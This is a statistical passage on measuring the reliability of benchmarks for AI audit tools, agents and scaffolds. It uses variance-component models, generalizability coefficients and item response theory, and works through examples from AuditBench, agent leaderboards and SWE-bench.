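The result of an audit depends on the tool, the agent, the task and chance, so researchers have to estimate their contributions together. In a *variance-component model*, each result is a sum of terms, one for each source and each interaction between sources. Researchers use the model to estimate how much each term typically varies, and can then predict how much a ranking of tools would change with other agents and tasks.

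### The full model

As before, p(a, k, j) is the probability that agent a solves task j with tool k. On the logit scale, the model is

logit p(a, k, j) = μ + T(k) + A(a) + J(j) + TA(k, a) + TJ(k, j) + AJ(a, j) + TAJ(k, a, j).

Here μ is the overall average, and every other term is a deviation that averages zero:

| Term | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| T, tool | How much better than average the tool is, over all agents and tasks | V(T) |
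| A, agent | How much better than average the agent is, over all tools and tasks | V(A) |
| J, task | How much easier than average the task is | V(J) |
| TA, tool–agent | How much better the tool works for this agent than for agents in general | V(TA) |
| TJ, tool–task | How much better the tool works on this task than on tasks in general | V(TJ) |
| AJ, agent–task | How much better this agent does on this task than the two averages predict, whatever the tool | V(AJ) |
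| TAJ, three-way | What remains, such as a clue about one target that only one agent follows up | V(TAJ) |

Researchers see only successes and failures, so the model also needs a term for chance differences between runs. One can picture each run as adding a random number to the logit and succeeding if the total is above zero. If the random numbers follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution, a logit of 0.41 gives a 60% chance of success, as it should. The variance of that distribution is π²/3 ≈ 3.29, so the choice of scale fixes V(run) at 3.29, while the other variances depend on the data.

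A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why the chance term matters. They ran three language models in four scaffolds on 15 simulated customer-service tasks, once each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in three of the scaffolds and by three tasks in the fourth. The two-task difference between those margins could easily be luck rather than an interaction between model and scaffold. In a variance-component model, such differences count as interaction only to the extent that they exceed what chance would produce.

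### Estimating the components

The calculation is simplest in a balanced design, where every agent uses every tool on every task for the same number of runs. It starts from *mean squares*, which are sums of squares, as in the earlier tables, each divided by its *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent deviations in that sum. Twelve tools have 11 degrees of freedom, because the twelfth deviation follows from the others.

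The mean square for tools reflects more than V(T). Tool averages also differ because some tools happened to suit the agents and tasks in the sample, and because some had lucky runs. With n_a agents, n_j tasks and n_r runs per combination, the mean squares (MS) have these expected values:

- MS(run) = V(run)
- MS(TAJ) = V(run) + n_r V(TAJ)
- MS(TA) = V(run) + n_r V(TAJ) + n_j n_r V(TA)
- MS(TJ) = V(run) + n_r V(TAJ) + n_a n_r V(TJ)
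- MS(T) = V(run) + n_r V(TAJ) + n_j n_r V(TA) + n_a n_r V(TJ) + n_a n_j n_r V(T)

Subtraction then isolates each component. For the tools,

V(T) = [MS(T) − MS(TA) − MS(TJ) + MS(TAJ)] / (n_a n_j n_r).

The formula adds MS(TAJ) back because the two subtractions remove it twice.

*Systematic Observation*, a study of preschool children, has a table with the same structure. It crosses three levels of executive function with 44 children and 11 measures of academic skills, with one score per combination. The mean square is 634.50 for the levels, 17.85 for their interaction with children, 95.85 for their interaction with measures, and 1.76 for the three-way interaction. The component for levels is therefore

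(634.50 − 17.85 − 95.85 + 1.76) / (44 × 11) = 1.08.

The estimate's standard error is 0.93, although the table contains 1,452 scores. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the factor having only three levels. Subtraction can produce a negative variance estimate, which researchers usually replace with zero.

Mean squares work better for scores in points than for logits, and they require a complete table. For pass-or-fail results with gaps, researchers fit a *mixed model* by finding the variances that make the observed data most probable. The two methods normally agree when the design is balanced and the scores are numerical. In *How many prompts, models, and runs*, Kishore (2026) simulated 7,200 scores that language models might give to written requests, and the two methods' estimates matched to three decimals. Deleting 3% of the scores at random changed no variance component by more than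 0.001.

Real leaderboards are missing far more data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyzes one with 54 language models and 13 scaffolds, where most combinations are missing. In such data, an ordinary mixed model can estimate a component as exactly zero because there is too little information about it. It did so for both language models and scaffolds on USACO, a set of programming-contest problems attempted with only two scaffolds. A Bayesian model, which starts from a *prior* assumption about which values are plausible, estimated their shares of the variance at 5% and 9%, respectively. With only two scaffolds, part of that 9% probably comes from the prior. The advantage of the Bayesian model is that it reports a range of plausible values for each component.

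The interval for a variance component is wide when its source has few levels. If three agents' averages are known exactly and agents' skills follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for V(A) runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. With four agents, it runs from a third to 14 times. It takes about 30 agents to narrow it to between 0.6 and 1.8 times the estimate. More tasks or runs don't help, because they only make the averages of the same few agents more precise. In Kishore's simulation, the variance among three models was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

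Interactions are hard to estimate with few agents because one unusual agent can affect several tool-agent pairings at once, as Gemini did in the CHIVE evaluation. If each pairing were a separate draw, twelve tools and three agents would provide 11 × 2 = 22 independent deviations for V(TA), giving an interval from about 0.6 to 2 times the estimate. When one agent affects several pairings, the true uncertainty is closer to that of a sample of three.

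### The generalizability coefficient

*Generalizability theory*, which comes from educational testing, is the standard way to turn variance components into a measure of reliability. A medical student's mark in a clinical exam depends on the student, the examiner, the case, and the actor who plays the patient. Classical test theory combines everything except the student's true score into a single error term, whereas generalizability theory estimates the variance from each source separately. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on the theory in 1963. Shavelson and Webb later reviewed it in *Generalizability Theory*, and Robert Brennan wrote a standard textbook on the subject.

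*Medical education assessment* (Tavakol and Brennan, 2013) summarizes the vocabulary of generalizability theory. The *object of measurement* is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish, such as students. The *facets* are the other sources of variation, such as examiners and cases. An object's *universe score* is its average over all the conditions the researcher would accept as equivalent. A *G study* estimates the variance components, and a *D study* uses them to predict how reliable a planned design would be.

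In an audit benchmark, the tools are the object of measurement, and agents and tasks are the facets. Suppose every tool is tested with the same n_a agents on the same n_j tasks, with n_r runs of each combination. On the logit scale, the average for tool k is

μ + T(k) + average A + average J + average AJ + average TA + average TJ + average TAJ + average run noise.

To rank two tools, we subtract one tool's average score from the other's. The terms that don't depend on the tool (μ, A, J and AJ) cancel, provided that every tool is tested with the same agents and tasks, weighted the same way. A benchmark with a weak agent and very hard tasks can therefore still rank tools correctly, as long as scores stay away from 0 and 100%. Ranking tools by uplift gives the same order as ranking them by success on this scale, because uplift subtracts the same baseline from each tool's score.

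The terms that involve the tool don't cancel. An average of n independent values has 1/n of their variance, so the error in the ranking has variance

V(error) = V(TA)/n_a + V(TJ)/n_j + V(TAJ)/(n_a n_j) + V(run)/(n_a n_j n_r).

The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the spread in observed tool averages that reflects lasting differences between tools:

coefficient = V(T) / [V(T) + V(error)].

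It is also the expected correlation between tool averages from two benchmarks that test the same tools with different agents, tasks and runs.

A different coefficient applies when the score itself matters, such as when a tool must reach 50% success. An easy set of tasks would inflate that score, so the variances of A, J and AJ, divided by the numbers of agents and tasks, also count as error. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025) gives an example with two facets. The variance of interest is 0.25 and the error in the ranking is 0.09, so the coefficient for ranking is 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.74. Including effects that shift everyone's score equally raises the error to 0.12 and lowers the coefficient for the scores themselves to 0.25 / 0.37 = 0.68. The gap is often larger in practice. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* finds that several agent benchmarks rank models fairly well,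 although the reliability of the scores themselves is near zero.

### The ceiling with one agent

Suppose the components have the following values, which are invented but plausible:

| Component | Variance (squared logits) |
|---|---|
| Tool | 0.20 |
| Tool–agent | 0.15 |
| Tool–task | 0.60 |
| Three-way | 0.30 |
| Run | 3.29 |

A typical tool then differs from the average by √0.20 ≈ 0.45 logits, which would raise a success rate of 35.5% to about 46%.

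With one agent, 56 tasks and 16 runs of each combination, as in AuditBench, the error variance is

0.15/1 + 0.60/56 + 0.30/56 + 3.29/896 ≈ 0.170,

and the coefficient is 0.20 / 0.370 = 0.54. Tool–agent variance makes up nearly nine tenths of the error, because it is the only component that the design doesn't average over anything. As the number of tasks grows, the other three terms shrink toward zero but this one doesn't, so the coefficient approaches a ceiling:

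V(T) / [V(T) + V(TA)] = 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57.

The result is different if the auditor will always use that one agent. The tool–agent effect is then part of what the auditor wants to know, so it moves from the error to the numerator:

| Tasks (one agent, 16 runs each) | Coefficient for agents in general | Coefficient for this agent only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 14 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 56 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
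| 200 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 0.57 | 1.00 |

So results that are an excellent guide to which tool suits one agent can be a mediocre guide to which tool is better in general. If two laboratories each tested the same 12 tools on unlimited tasks but with different agents, their tool averages would have an expected correlation of 0.57. If the effects were normally distributed, the laboratories would disagree about the order of roughly 31% of tool pairs, or 20 of the 66.

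Rerunning a benchmark with the same model and prompt would not reveal how much the results depend on that choice, because each run reproduces the same model's peculiarities. In Kishore's simulation, repeated runs with the same model and prompt agreed closely, with a median reliability of 0.93. The coefficient for one run of one model and prompt was lower, at 0.74, because another acceptable model or prompt would have ranked the texts somewhat differently.

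Adding agents raises the ceiling, because the tool–agent variance is divided by the number of agents. With the invented components, the ceiling would be 0.73 with two agents, 0.84 with four and 0.91 with eight. This assumes that the agents' peculiarities are independent. Agents built on one company's models may respond to a tool in similar ways, in which case adding them would raise the ceiling by less.

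No one can calculate the ceiling for AuditBench itself, because the overall success rates of its 12 tools all come from a single agent. Converted to logits, these rates have a variance of about 0.19, which combines V(T) and V(TA) with a little task and run noise. The ranking would carry over to other agents almost perfectly if this variance were nearly all V(T), but the ceiling would be about 0.5 if V(TA) made up half of it. Estimating the split requires at least a second agent.

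### Reliability of agent leaderboards

Leaderboards for AI agents provide real estimates of a similar ceiling. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, language models are the objects of measurement, and scaffolds have the role that agents have in a ranking of tools. The paper analyzes 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks, all from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, have enough data for separate estimates. The other 13 contribute only to a combined analysis.

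For each of the nine, the researchers calculated one coefficient for ranking complete systems, each consisting of a model in a particular scaffold, and another for ranking the models alone. Differences between scaffolds, and between how well they suit each model, count as signal in the first coefficient. In the second, a model's advantage with a particular scaffold counts as error. Five of the benchmarks show the range:

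| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Models alone | Models alone, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific results) | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using live websites) | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

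Across all nine benchmarks, the reliability coefficient was 0.94 to 0.99 for systems but 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. Unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.097, with the largest increase on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web has the most tasks in the table and the lowest reliability for models. Its 300 tasks can measure very precisely how well a model works in each of two scaffolds, but results from two scaffolds are weak evidence of how it would do in a third.

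The researchers also estimated how closely model rankings agree between two scaffolds (1 is perfect agreement). The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web is wide, from 0.004 to 0.58, because no benchmark had more than three scaffolds. On the weakest benchmarks, the contrast between systems and models is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty, but the ceilings are only approximate.

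Estimates of some components also depend heavily on the method. The Bayesian model attributed 1 to 11% of the variance to interactions between models and tasks. A method based on distances between scores, which makes fewer assumptions, attributed 40 to 57% to them. That method has no separate term for unexplained variation, so some of the variance it attributes to interactions is probably noise. Linear models err by leaving too much variance unexplained. One fitted to the pass-or-fail results of the whole leaderboard left 46% unexplained, compared with 17% for the Bayesian logit model.

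These results make it plausible that a ranking of tools made with one agent would apply poorly to other agents, but they don't measure the tool–agent variance, V(TA), in audits. A scaffold controls everything a model does during a task, while an agent can often ignore an unhelpful tool. V(TA) could therefore be smaller than the variance between models and scaffolds. It could also be larger, since some tools return output that only a capable agent can interpret.

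### A safety score with a very uncertain coefficient

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models keep their relative positions on safety tests when the test or the scaffold changes. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks on social bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. They answered both directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 graded answers in total.

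The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in individual answers, and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. Neither figure measures how reliably the tests rank models, since only interactions with the model change the ranking. Some of these interactions were large. One scaffold, which split each question into parts for separate copies of the model to answer, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the flattery questions by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

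Gringras estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.25 for ranking models by their average over all benchmarks and scaffolds. Interaction between models and benchmarks made up 58.8% of the total estimated variance. The variance among models was about 0.0007, so the standard deviation was less than 3 percentage points. The predicted coefficient rises to 0.51 with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks instead of four of each.

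The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from 0.00 to 0.88, so the ranking could be anywhere from useless to very good. The calculation used only five models, because a sixth had no valid results on the flattery benchmark. Even sixty thousand answers could not make the estimate precise with so few models. The estimate also changed a lot depending on the data used. It was 0.58 without the flattery benchmark, 0.37 with all six models and the missing results left missing, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. Gringras concludes that a single combined score should not decide whether a developer releases a model, which seems right because the score's reliability is unknown.

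A benchmark of interpretability tools would have the same problem with only a few tools. With 12 tools, the interval for the variance among tools would run from about half the estimate to three times the estimate, even if each tool's average were exact. A D study based on a pilot experiment should therefore report a range of predicted coefficients.

### Tools are a chosen set

V(T) may seem to have no meaning, because nobody draws tools at random. Sheshadri and colleagues picked the 12 tools in AuditBench, three of which are improved versions of three others, and it is hard to say what population they represent.

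But the argument for the ceiling holds even if the tools aren't a sample from a population. V(T) can be the variance among the tools in the benchmark, and the formula stays the same. One can also compare two particular tools without using V(T). With the invented components, one agent and unlimited tasks, the measured difference between the tools estimates their average difference across agents with a standard error of √(2 × 0.15) ≈ 0.55 logits. If one tool scores 50% and the other 37%, the gap is only about one standard error. This calculation requires an assumption about how agents vary, but not about how the tools were selected.

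The choice of tools affects the size of the coefficient. If adding a few very bad tools doubled V(T) to 0.40, the ceiling with one agent would rise from 0.57 to 0.73, although the benchmark would be no better at telling the good tools apart. Conversely, the coefficient falls on leaderboards when the leading models become more alike. A coefficient therefore applies only to the set of tools it was calculated from, and a benchmark should report the variance components and the standard errors of individual comparisons alongside it.

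Treating tools as a sample also helps predict how they will perform with a new agent. The top-ranked tool probably ranks first partly because it happened to suit the agent tested. If a tool scores 1 logit above average with one agent on unlimited tasks, and the invented components hold, the best prediction is that it will score 0.57 logits above average with a new agent. This correction makes sense only if the tools are broadly similar in kind. AuditBench's scaffolded tools clearly form their own group, so it would be better to adjust each of them toward that group's average than toward the average of all 12 tools.

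The objection is more serious for agents, because the ceiling depends on them. Agents count as random, in the sense used earlier for tasks, only if another set of the same size would serve equally well, as *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* explains. This means they have to be interchangeable with the agents that auditors will use, though they don't have to be chosen by lottery.

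That is doubtful if a tool's developers tuned its package for the agent in the benchmark, or if next year's agents are much more capable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* acknowledges a similar problem with scaffolds, which developers often design together with the benchmarks that test them. In these cases, the estimate of V(TA) from the benchmark's agents may be too small, which would make the calculated coefficient too high.

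A benchmark can avoid this problem by treating its agents as fixed and limiting its conclusions to them. In Kishore's simulation, treating three models as the only ones of interest raised the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure is correct, but it applies only to how those three models would judge the texts. Similarly, a benchmark with three fixed agents can show an auditor which tools work best on average for those three, which is enough if the auditor plans to use them all.

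## Latent-trait models: placing tools, agents and tasks on one scale

Variance components measure how much tools, agents and tasks vary, but not how any particular one compares with the rest. A *latent-trait model* gives each tool, agent and task a position on a common scale and models each success or failure as depending on those positions. The approach comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory and lets testers compare students who took different exams.

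### From the Rasch model to crossed effects

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. Each test taker has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and

logit of success = ability − difficulty.

A test taker with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1, and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave them unchanged, and researchers choose the zero point by convention. If the model holds, two test takers differ by the same number of logits on every question. Among people who answered the same questions, the total score then contains all the information the answers provide about ability, regardless of which questions they got right.

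Some questions separate strong test takers from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model therefore multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by the question's *discrimination*. A test taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time with a discrimination of 2, compared with 73% with a discrimination of 1. As *Position* (2025) points out, two language models that answer equally many questions correctly may end up with different abilities, depending on how discriminating the questions they missed were. A tool's effect would also depend on discrimination. A tool that raised an agent's ability by one unit would add two logits on a task with discrimination 2 and half a logit on a task with discrimination 0.5. In the Rasch model, the same results would look like an interaction between tool and task.

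A third parameter sets a minimum success rate to account for guessing. In an audit that accepts ten guesses, this parameter would be the rate at which at least one guess is right by luck. If that rate were 10%, an observed success rate of 35.5% would mean that the agent identified the behavior by means other than luck in (0.355 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 28% of runs.

Some exams have examiners as well as questions. In 1989, John Michael Linacre published the *many-facet Rasch model*, which subtracts the examiner's severity:

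logit of success = ability − difficulty − severity.

A benchmark could treat tools as a facet in the same way, with a helpful tool acting like a lenient examiner. But the basic model assumes that an examiner is equally severe with everyone, so a tool would have to add the same number of logits for every agent on every task. AuditBench and CHIVE give good reasons to doubt that tools do this.

*Explanatory Item Response Models*, edited by Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson (2004), treats all of these models as forms of regression, so known properties can explain part of an ability or difficulty. For example, a target's difficulty could depend on its training recipe, plus a remainder specific to that target. The effects can also be random and crossed, in which case the model assumes that abilities, difficulties and interactions come from normal distributions and estimates the variance of each, called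 a variance component.

### The audit version

For agent a, tool k and task j, an explanatory model of an audit is

logit p(a, k, j) = A(a) + T(k) + TA(k, a) − D(j) + TJ(k, j).

It is convenient to make the condition without a tool the zero point, so that T, TA and TJ are all zero there. The terms then correspond to quantities defined earlier, now measured in logits:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
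| A(a) | The agent's solo skill |
| T(k) | The tool's average uplift |
| TA(k, a) | The agent's skill with the tool |
| D(j) | The task's difficulty without a tool |
| TJ(k, j) | How much more the tool helps on this task than on an average one |

Suppose an agent with a solo skill of −0.5 faces a task of difficulty 0.4. Without a tool, the logit is −0.9 and the agent succeeds 29% of the time. Now give the agent a tool whose average uplift is 1.0, but which helps this agent 0.3 less than average and helps on this task 0.6 more. The logit becomes −0.5 + 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.4, and the success rate rises to 60%. The tool adds 1.3 logits here, but would add only 1.0 for an average agent and task.

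This is almost the same model as in the previous section. Difficulty replaces easiness, the abilities and difficulties absorb the overall average, and the agent–task and three-way terms are missing. Those terms should be included when a benchmark has enough repeated runs. The variances can differ between the two forms because an uplift is a difference between two conditions. If each condition, including the one without a tool, has its own independent tool–agent effect with variance V(TA), the uplift's tool–agent term has variance 2V(TA).

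The individual estimates are useful for prediction. Suppose one laboratory has tested agent A with some tools and another has tested agent B with others. If the two experiments have enough in common to share a scale, the sum A(a) + T(k) predicts how agent A would do with B's tools. V(TA) determines the typical size of the prediction error.

Leaving out an interaction can make the remaining estimates look more precise than they are. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) uses a model with the same structure, with the drug in place of the tool and the symptoms on a 17-item questionnaire in place of the tasks. Across 5,313 patients in 24 trials, the drugs helped on average, but their effects on individual symptoms had a standard deviation nearly as large as the average effect. In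 simulations, ignoring this variation made standard errors up to 50% too small.

It could also create false interactions between the treatment and patients' initial severity if the treatment affected common symptoms more than rare ones, or the reverse. An audit benchmark has a similar risk. Suppose a tool helps only on easy tasks. Strong agents already solve those tasks without it, so the tool will seem to suit weak agents, even if every agent uses it equally well.

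*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) simulated a treatment whose effect averaged 2 but varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 1. A model that assumed the same effect for everyone gave substantially biased estimates. This is a reason to include the tool–agent term when modeling tool uplift, even if the goal is to estimate only the average.

### Percentage points or logits

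A tool that is worth one logit has very different effects in percentage points:

| Without the tool | With the tool | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | +7.5 |
| 50% | 73% | +23 |
| 95% | 98% | +3 |

The tool and the agents do not interact on the logit scale, and the uplifts in points differ only because the agents started at different levels. Someone who compared uplifts in points would wrongly conclude that the tool suits agents of medium skill.

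Real data from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified show a milder case. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a scaffold from EPAM solved 95 more of the 500 tasks than the SWE-agent scaffold did. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its lead was 51 tasks with the newer Claude Sonnet 4. The first lead, from about 34% to 53%, is 0.79 logits. The second is at most about 0.54 logits, since no system in the data solved more than 79% of the tasks. The lead shrinks on both scales, but by less on the logit scale.

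AuditBench contains a larger interaction that the scale can't explain. On document-trained targets with SFT, scaffolded text completion raised success from 40.2% to 86.6%, or about 2.3 logits. On transcript-trained targets with KTO, the average across tools was 22.2%. A gain of 2.3 logits from there would have raised success to about 73%, but no tool improved on the default agent by more than 2.1 points. The low starting rate explains little of this shortfall, so the tools did help less on these targets.

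An average effect can be positive on one scale and negative on another. On the two AuditBench behaviors compared earlier, Petri lowered the success rate from 94% to 58% on animal welfare and raised it from 27% to 64% on deferring to users, so the average rose slightly in percentage points. In logits, the average fell by 0.4, because the drop of 2.4 on animal welfare was a larger proportional change in the odds than the gain of 1.6 on deferring to users.

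Both averages are correct. Percentage points are the right scale for an auditor who wants to know how many more behaviors a tool would find on targets like these. Logits are better for judging whether a tool's effect is consistent, or for predicting its effect on harder tasks or weaker agents, because the gain in points depends heavily on the starting rate.

Converting a benchmark's overall percentages to logits understates a tool's effect when tasks vary in difficulty. For example, if a tool adds one logit to each of two tasks with success rates of 5% and 95%, the rates rise to 12.5% and 98%. Their average rises from 50% to 55%, which is only 0.2 logits. AuditBench's targets vary greatly in difficulty, so logits calculated from its overall scores understate the effects on individual targets. Fitting the model to the individual runs avoids this problem.

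The logit scale also magnifies small differences near 0 or 100%. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 language models scored above 0.95 on a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. These estimates rank the models more finely, but much of the ranking depends on a few failures. The raw rates are easier to use for someone who wants to know how often a model will misbehave.

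### Language models and scaffolds in coding

No one has published a fit of the audit version to a crossed experiment. The closest example is Okan Bulut's *Model or Scaffold?*, which separates the contributions of language models and scaffolds to coding. In Bulut's model, a coding agent's ability is the sum of random effects for the language model, the scaffold, and the particular pair. Task difficulty is also random and depends partly on the software project the task comes from.

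Bulut first tested the method on 160 simulated leaderboards, each with 15 language models and 6 scaffolds but results for only 30% or 60% of the 90 possible pairs. The estimated abilities of tested agents had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values. For untested pairs, predicted success rates were off by about 5 points on average when the pair effects had a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and by 14 to 15 points when it was 1.0. Running more of the pairs helped more than increasing the number of tasks from 200 to 500, which made little difference.

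Bulut then analyzed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, each covering all 500 tasks. The language model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the specific pairing of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 language models appeared in only one scaffold, so for most runs the split between language model and scaffold depended more on the statistical model's assumptions than on the data.

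To get a more trustworthy split, Bulut repeatedly removed runs whose language model appeared in only one scaffold, or whose scaffold appeared with only one language model. The 35 remaining runs covered 10 language models and 10 scaffolds:

| Data | Language model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
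| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The shares for the crossed SWE-bench runs are imprecise. The 95% intervals are 54 to 93% for the language model, 2 to 39% for the scaffold and 2 to 14% for the pair. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, provides better data. Its leaderboard has 143 runs, usually with five attempts at each task, and more than half of its language models appear in several scaffolds. Across all its runs, the intervals are 82 to 93% for the language model, 4 to 14% for the scaffold and 2 to 6% for the pair.

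Terminal-Bench also allows an independent check, because many of its language models have run in the same reference scaffold, Terminus 2. Bulut removed those runs, estimated each model's effect from runs in the other scaffolds, and compared it with the model's ability in Terminus 2. The correlation was 0.95 across the 25 models with both results.

Bulut's logit-scale model predicted new combinations of language model and scaffold much better than a rule that added averages in percentage points. On held-out SWE-bench runs whose language model and scaffold had each appeared elsewhere, but never together, its predicted success rates were off by 7.4 points on average, compared with 13.7 for the percentage-point rule. In a similar test on Terminal-Bench, the errors were 4.1 and 12.1 points. But averaging the same language model's other runs did about as well as the logit-scale model, with errors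 of 7.2 points on SWE-bench and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench, so knowing the scaffold added little.

The two-parameter model fitted the SWE-bench results better than the Rasch model, but the two models' ability estimates correlated at 0.995. Errors in the data mattered much more than the choice of model. Two runs had broken result files, one of which marked every task as a failure. Including these runs would have raised the variance of the pair effects from 0.29 to 1.67.

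### Does ability simply add up?

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) model an agent's ability as the sum of its language model's ability and its scaffold's, with no term for the specific pair. They tested eight formulas for combining the two abilities on SWE-bench Verified, including the larger of the two, the smaller, and their product. The sum predicted held-out results as well as any other formula, with an AUROC of 0.939. For new combinations of language model and scaffold, its AUROC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 0.949 and 0.935 for a model that had seen those agents' results.

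Bulut's tests, by contrast, clearly reject a purely additive model on both benchmarks. Ge and colleagues could have missed the pair effects for two reasons. First, their measure depends heavily on the tasks. A predictor that uses only how often other agents solved each task reaches 0.852 on SWE-bench Verified, so a moderate error in an agent's estimated ability barely affects the score. Second, the data can't reveal an interaction for a language model that appears in only one scaffold, because the model's ability estimate includes any effect specific to the pair. Ge and colleagues caution that the additive pattern may stop holding as developers train language models together with specialized scaffolds.

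Liu and colleagues tested directly whether the gap between two scaffolds depends on the language model, using nine cases from SWE-bench Verified in which two models had both run in the same two scaffolds. The interaction was significant in six of the nine after correction for multiple tests. In two of those six, the order of the scaffolds reversed. EPAM's scaffold did better than Agentless and AutoCodeRover with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse with GPT-4o, solving 26% of the tasks compared with 38 to 39% for the other two.

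These reversals are less certain than the tests suggest. EPAM submitted its scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and the submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The average of 263 put it ahead of the other two scaffolds by only about 10 to 20 tasks, judging from the size of the interactions. If only the first submission had been counted, EPAM's scaffold would have been behind the other two with both language models. The tests allowed for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for differences between submissions. If EPAM's run with GPT-4o used an early version, the scaffold may have improved later without being especially suited to Claude.

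Liu and colleagues also fitted an additive model to 20 combinations of 10 scaffolds and 7 language models. It explained 98.9% of the variance in scores, which seems to contradict their interaction tests. But the model has 16 free parameters (one overall average, nine for scaffolds and six for language models) and only 20 scores to fit, so it would fit well even if the interactions were large.

So pair effects probably exist, but their size is uncertain. In Bulut's analysis, the pair term combines true interaction with differences in version, attempt limit and prompt, and with chance variation between runs. Repeated submissions of the same pair differed more than measurement error could explain, so at least part of the term isn't interaction.

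Pair effects also matter more for tool benchmarks than their 4 to 5% share of the variance in ability suggests. That share is small because language models differ so much, but those differences cancel when scaffolds are compared using the same language model, so the pair variance is better compared with the scaffold variance. The pair variance is 0.31 and the scaffold variance 0.85 among the crossed SWE-bench runs, and they are 0.10 and 0.22 on Terminal-Bench as a whole. By the formula for the ceiling in the previous section, a ranking of scaffolds made with a single language model could have a generalizability coefficient of at most 0.85 / 1.16 ≈ 0.73 on the SWE-bench runs and 0.22 / 0.32 ≈ 0.69 on Terminal-Bench. Both figures are rough, and they are too low if much of the pair variance is noise, but they are not far above the invented 0.57 for interpretability tools.

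### How closely coding scaffolds resemble interpretability tools

A scaffold and a tool both change what a language model can do without changing its weights, but a scaffold changes more things at once. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) lists tool sets, control loops and methods of shortening the agent's history among the features that vary between coding scaffolds. In AuditBench, the agent's scaffold stays the same and each configuration adds one tool, so we would expect tools to differ less than scaffolds do. The AuditBench scores are consistent with this. The variance for tools, including tool–agent effects, is about 0.19, compared with 0.32 for scaffolds and pairs together on Terminal-Bench.

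A tool's effect can be measured as an absolute uplift, because an agent's performance without the tool provides a natural zero point. Coding agents always need some scaffold, so a scaffold's effect can only be measured relative to other scaffolds. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement explains that the test taker in a coding-agent benchmark is a combination of language model and scaffold, so the estimated ability partly reflects the scaffold.

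The biggest difference is probably the interaction with tasks. The information an interpretability tool provides may be decisive on one target and irrelevant on the next. Bulut's model has no term for interactions between scaffolds and tasks, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the equivalent of TJ. Such interactions could also undermine a promising way to save money. Bulut found that 25 tasks, chosen one at a time to match the agent's estimated ability, gave ability estimates that correlated at 0.98 with those from all 500. The method assumes that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone. If a new tool makes some hard targets easy and some easy targets hard, a short test could give a badly wrong estimate of its quality.

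The measured effect of scaffolds also depends on which ones are compared. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested three language models on scientific problems in two common general-purpose scaffolds. The scaffold accounted for just 1.5% of the explained variance. In a benchmark that compared two similar tools, the choice of tool could likewise explain little of the variance.

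### Few agents and many tasks

Item response theory was developed for exams that thousands of people take, but AI benchmarks often have few test takers and far more questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined the consequences in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, using 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical estimation methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few language models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell-shaped distribution. With 30 models, the simulations recovered task parameters poorly.

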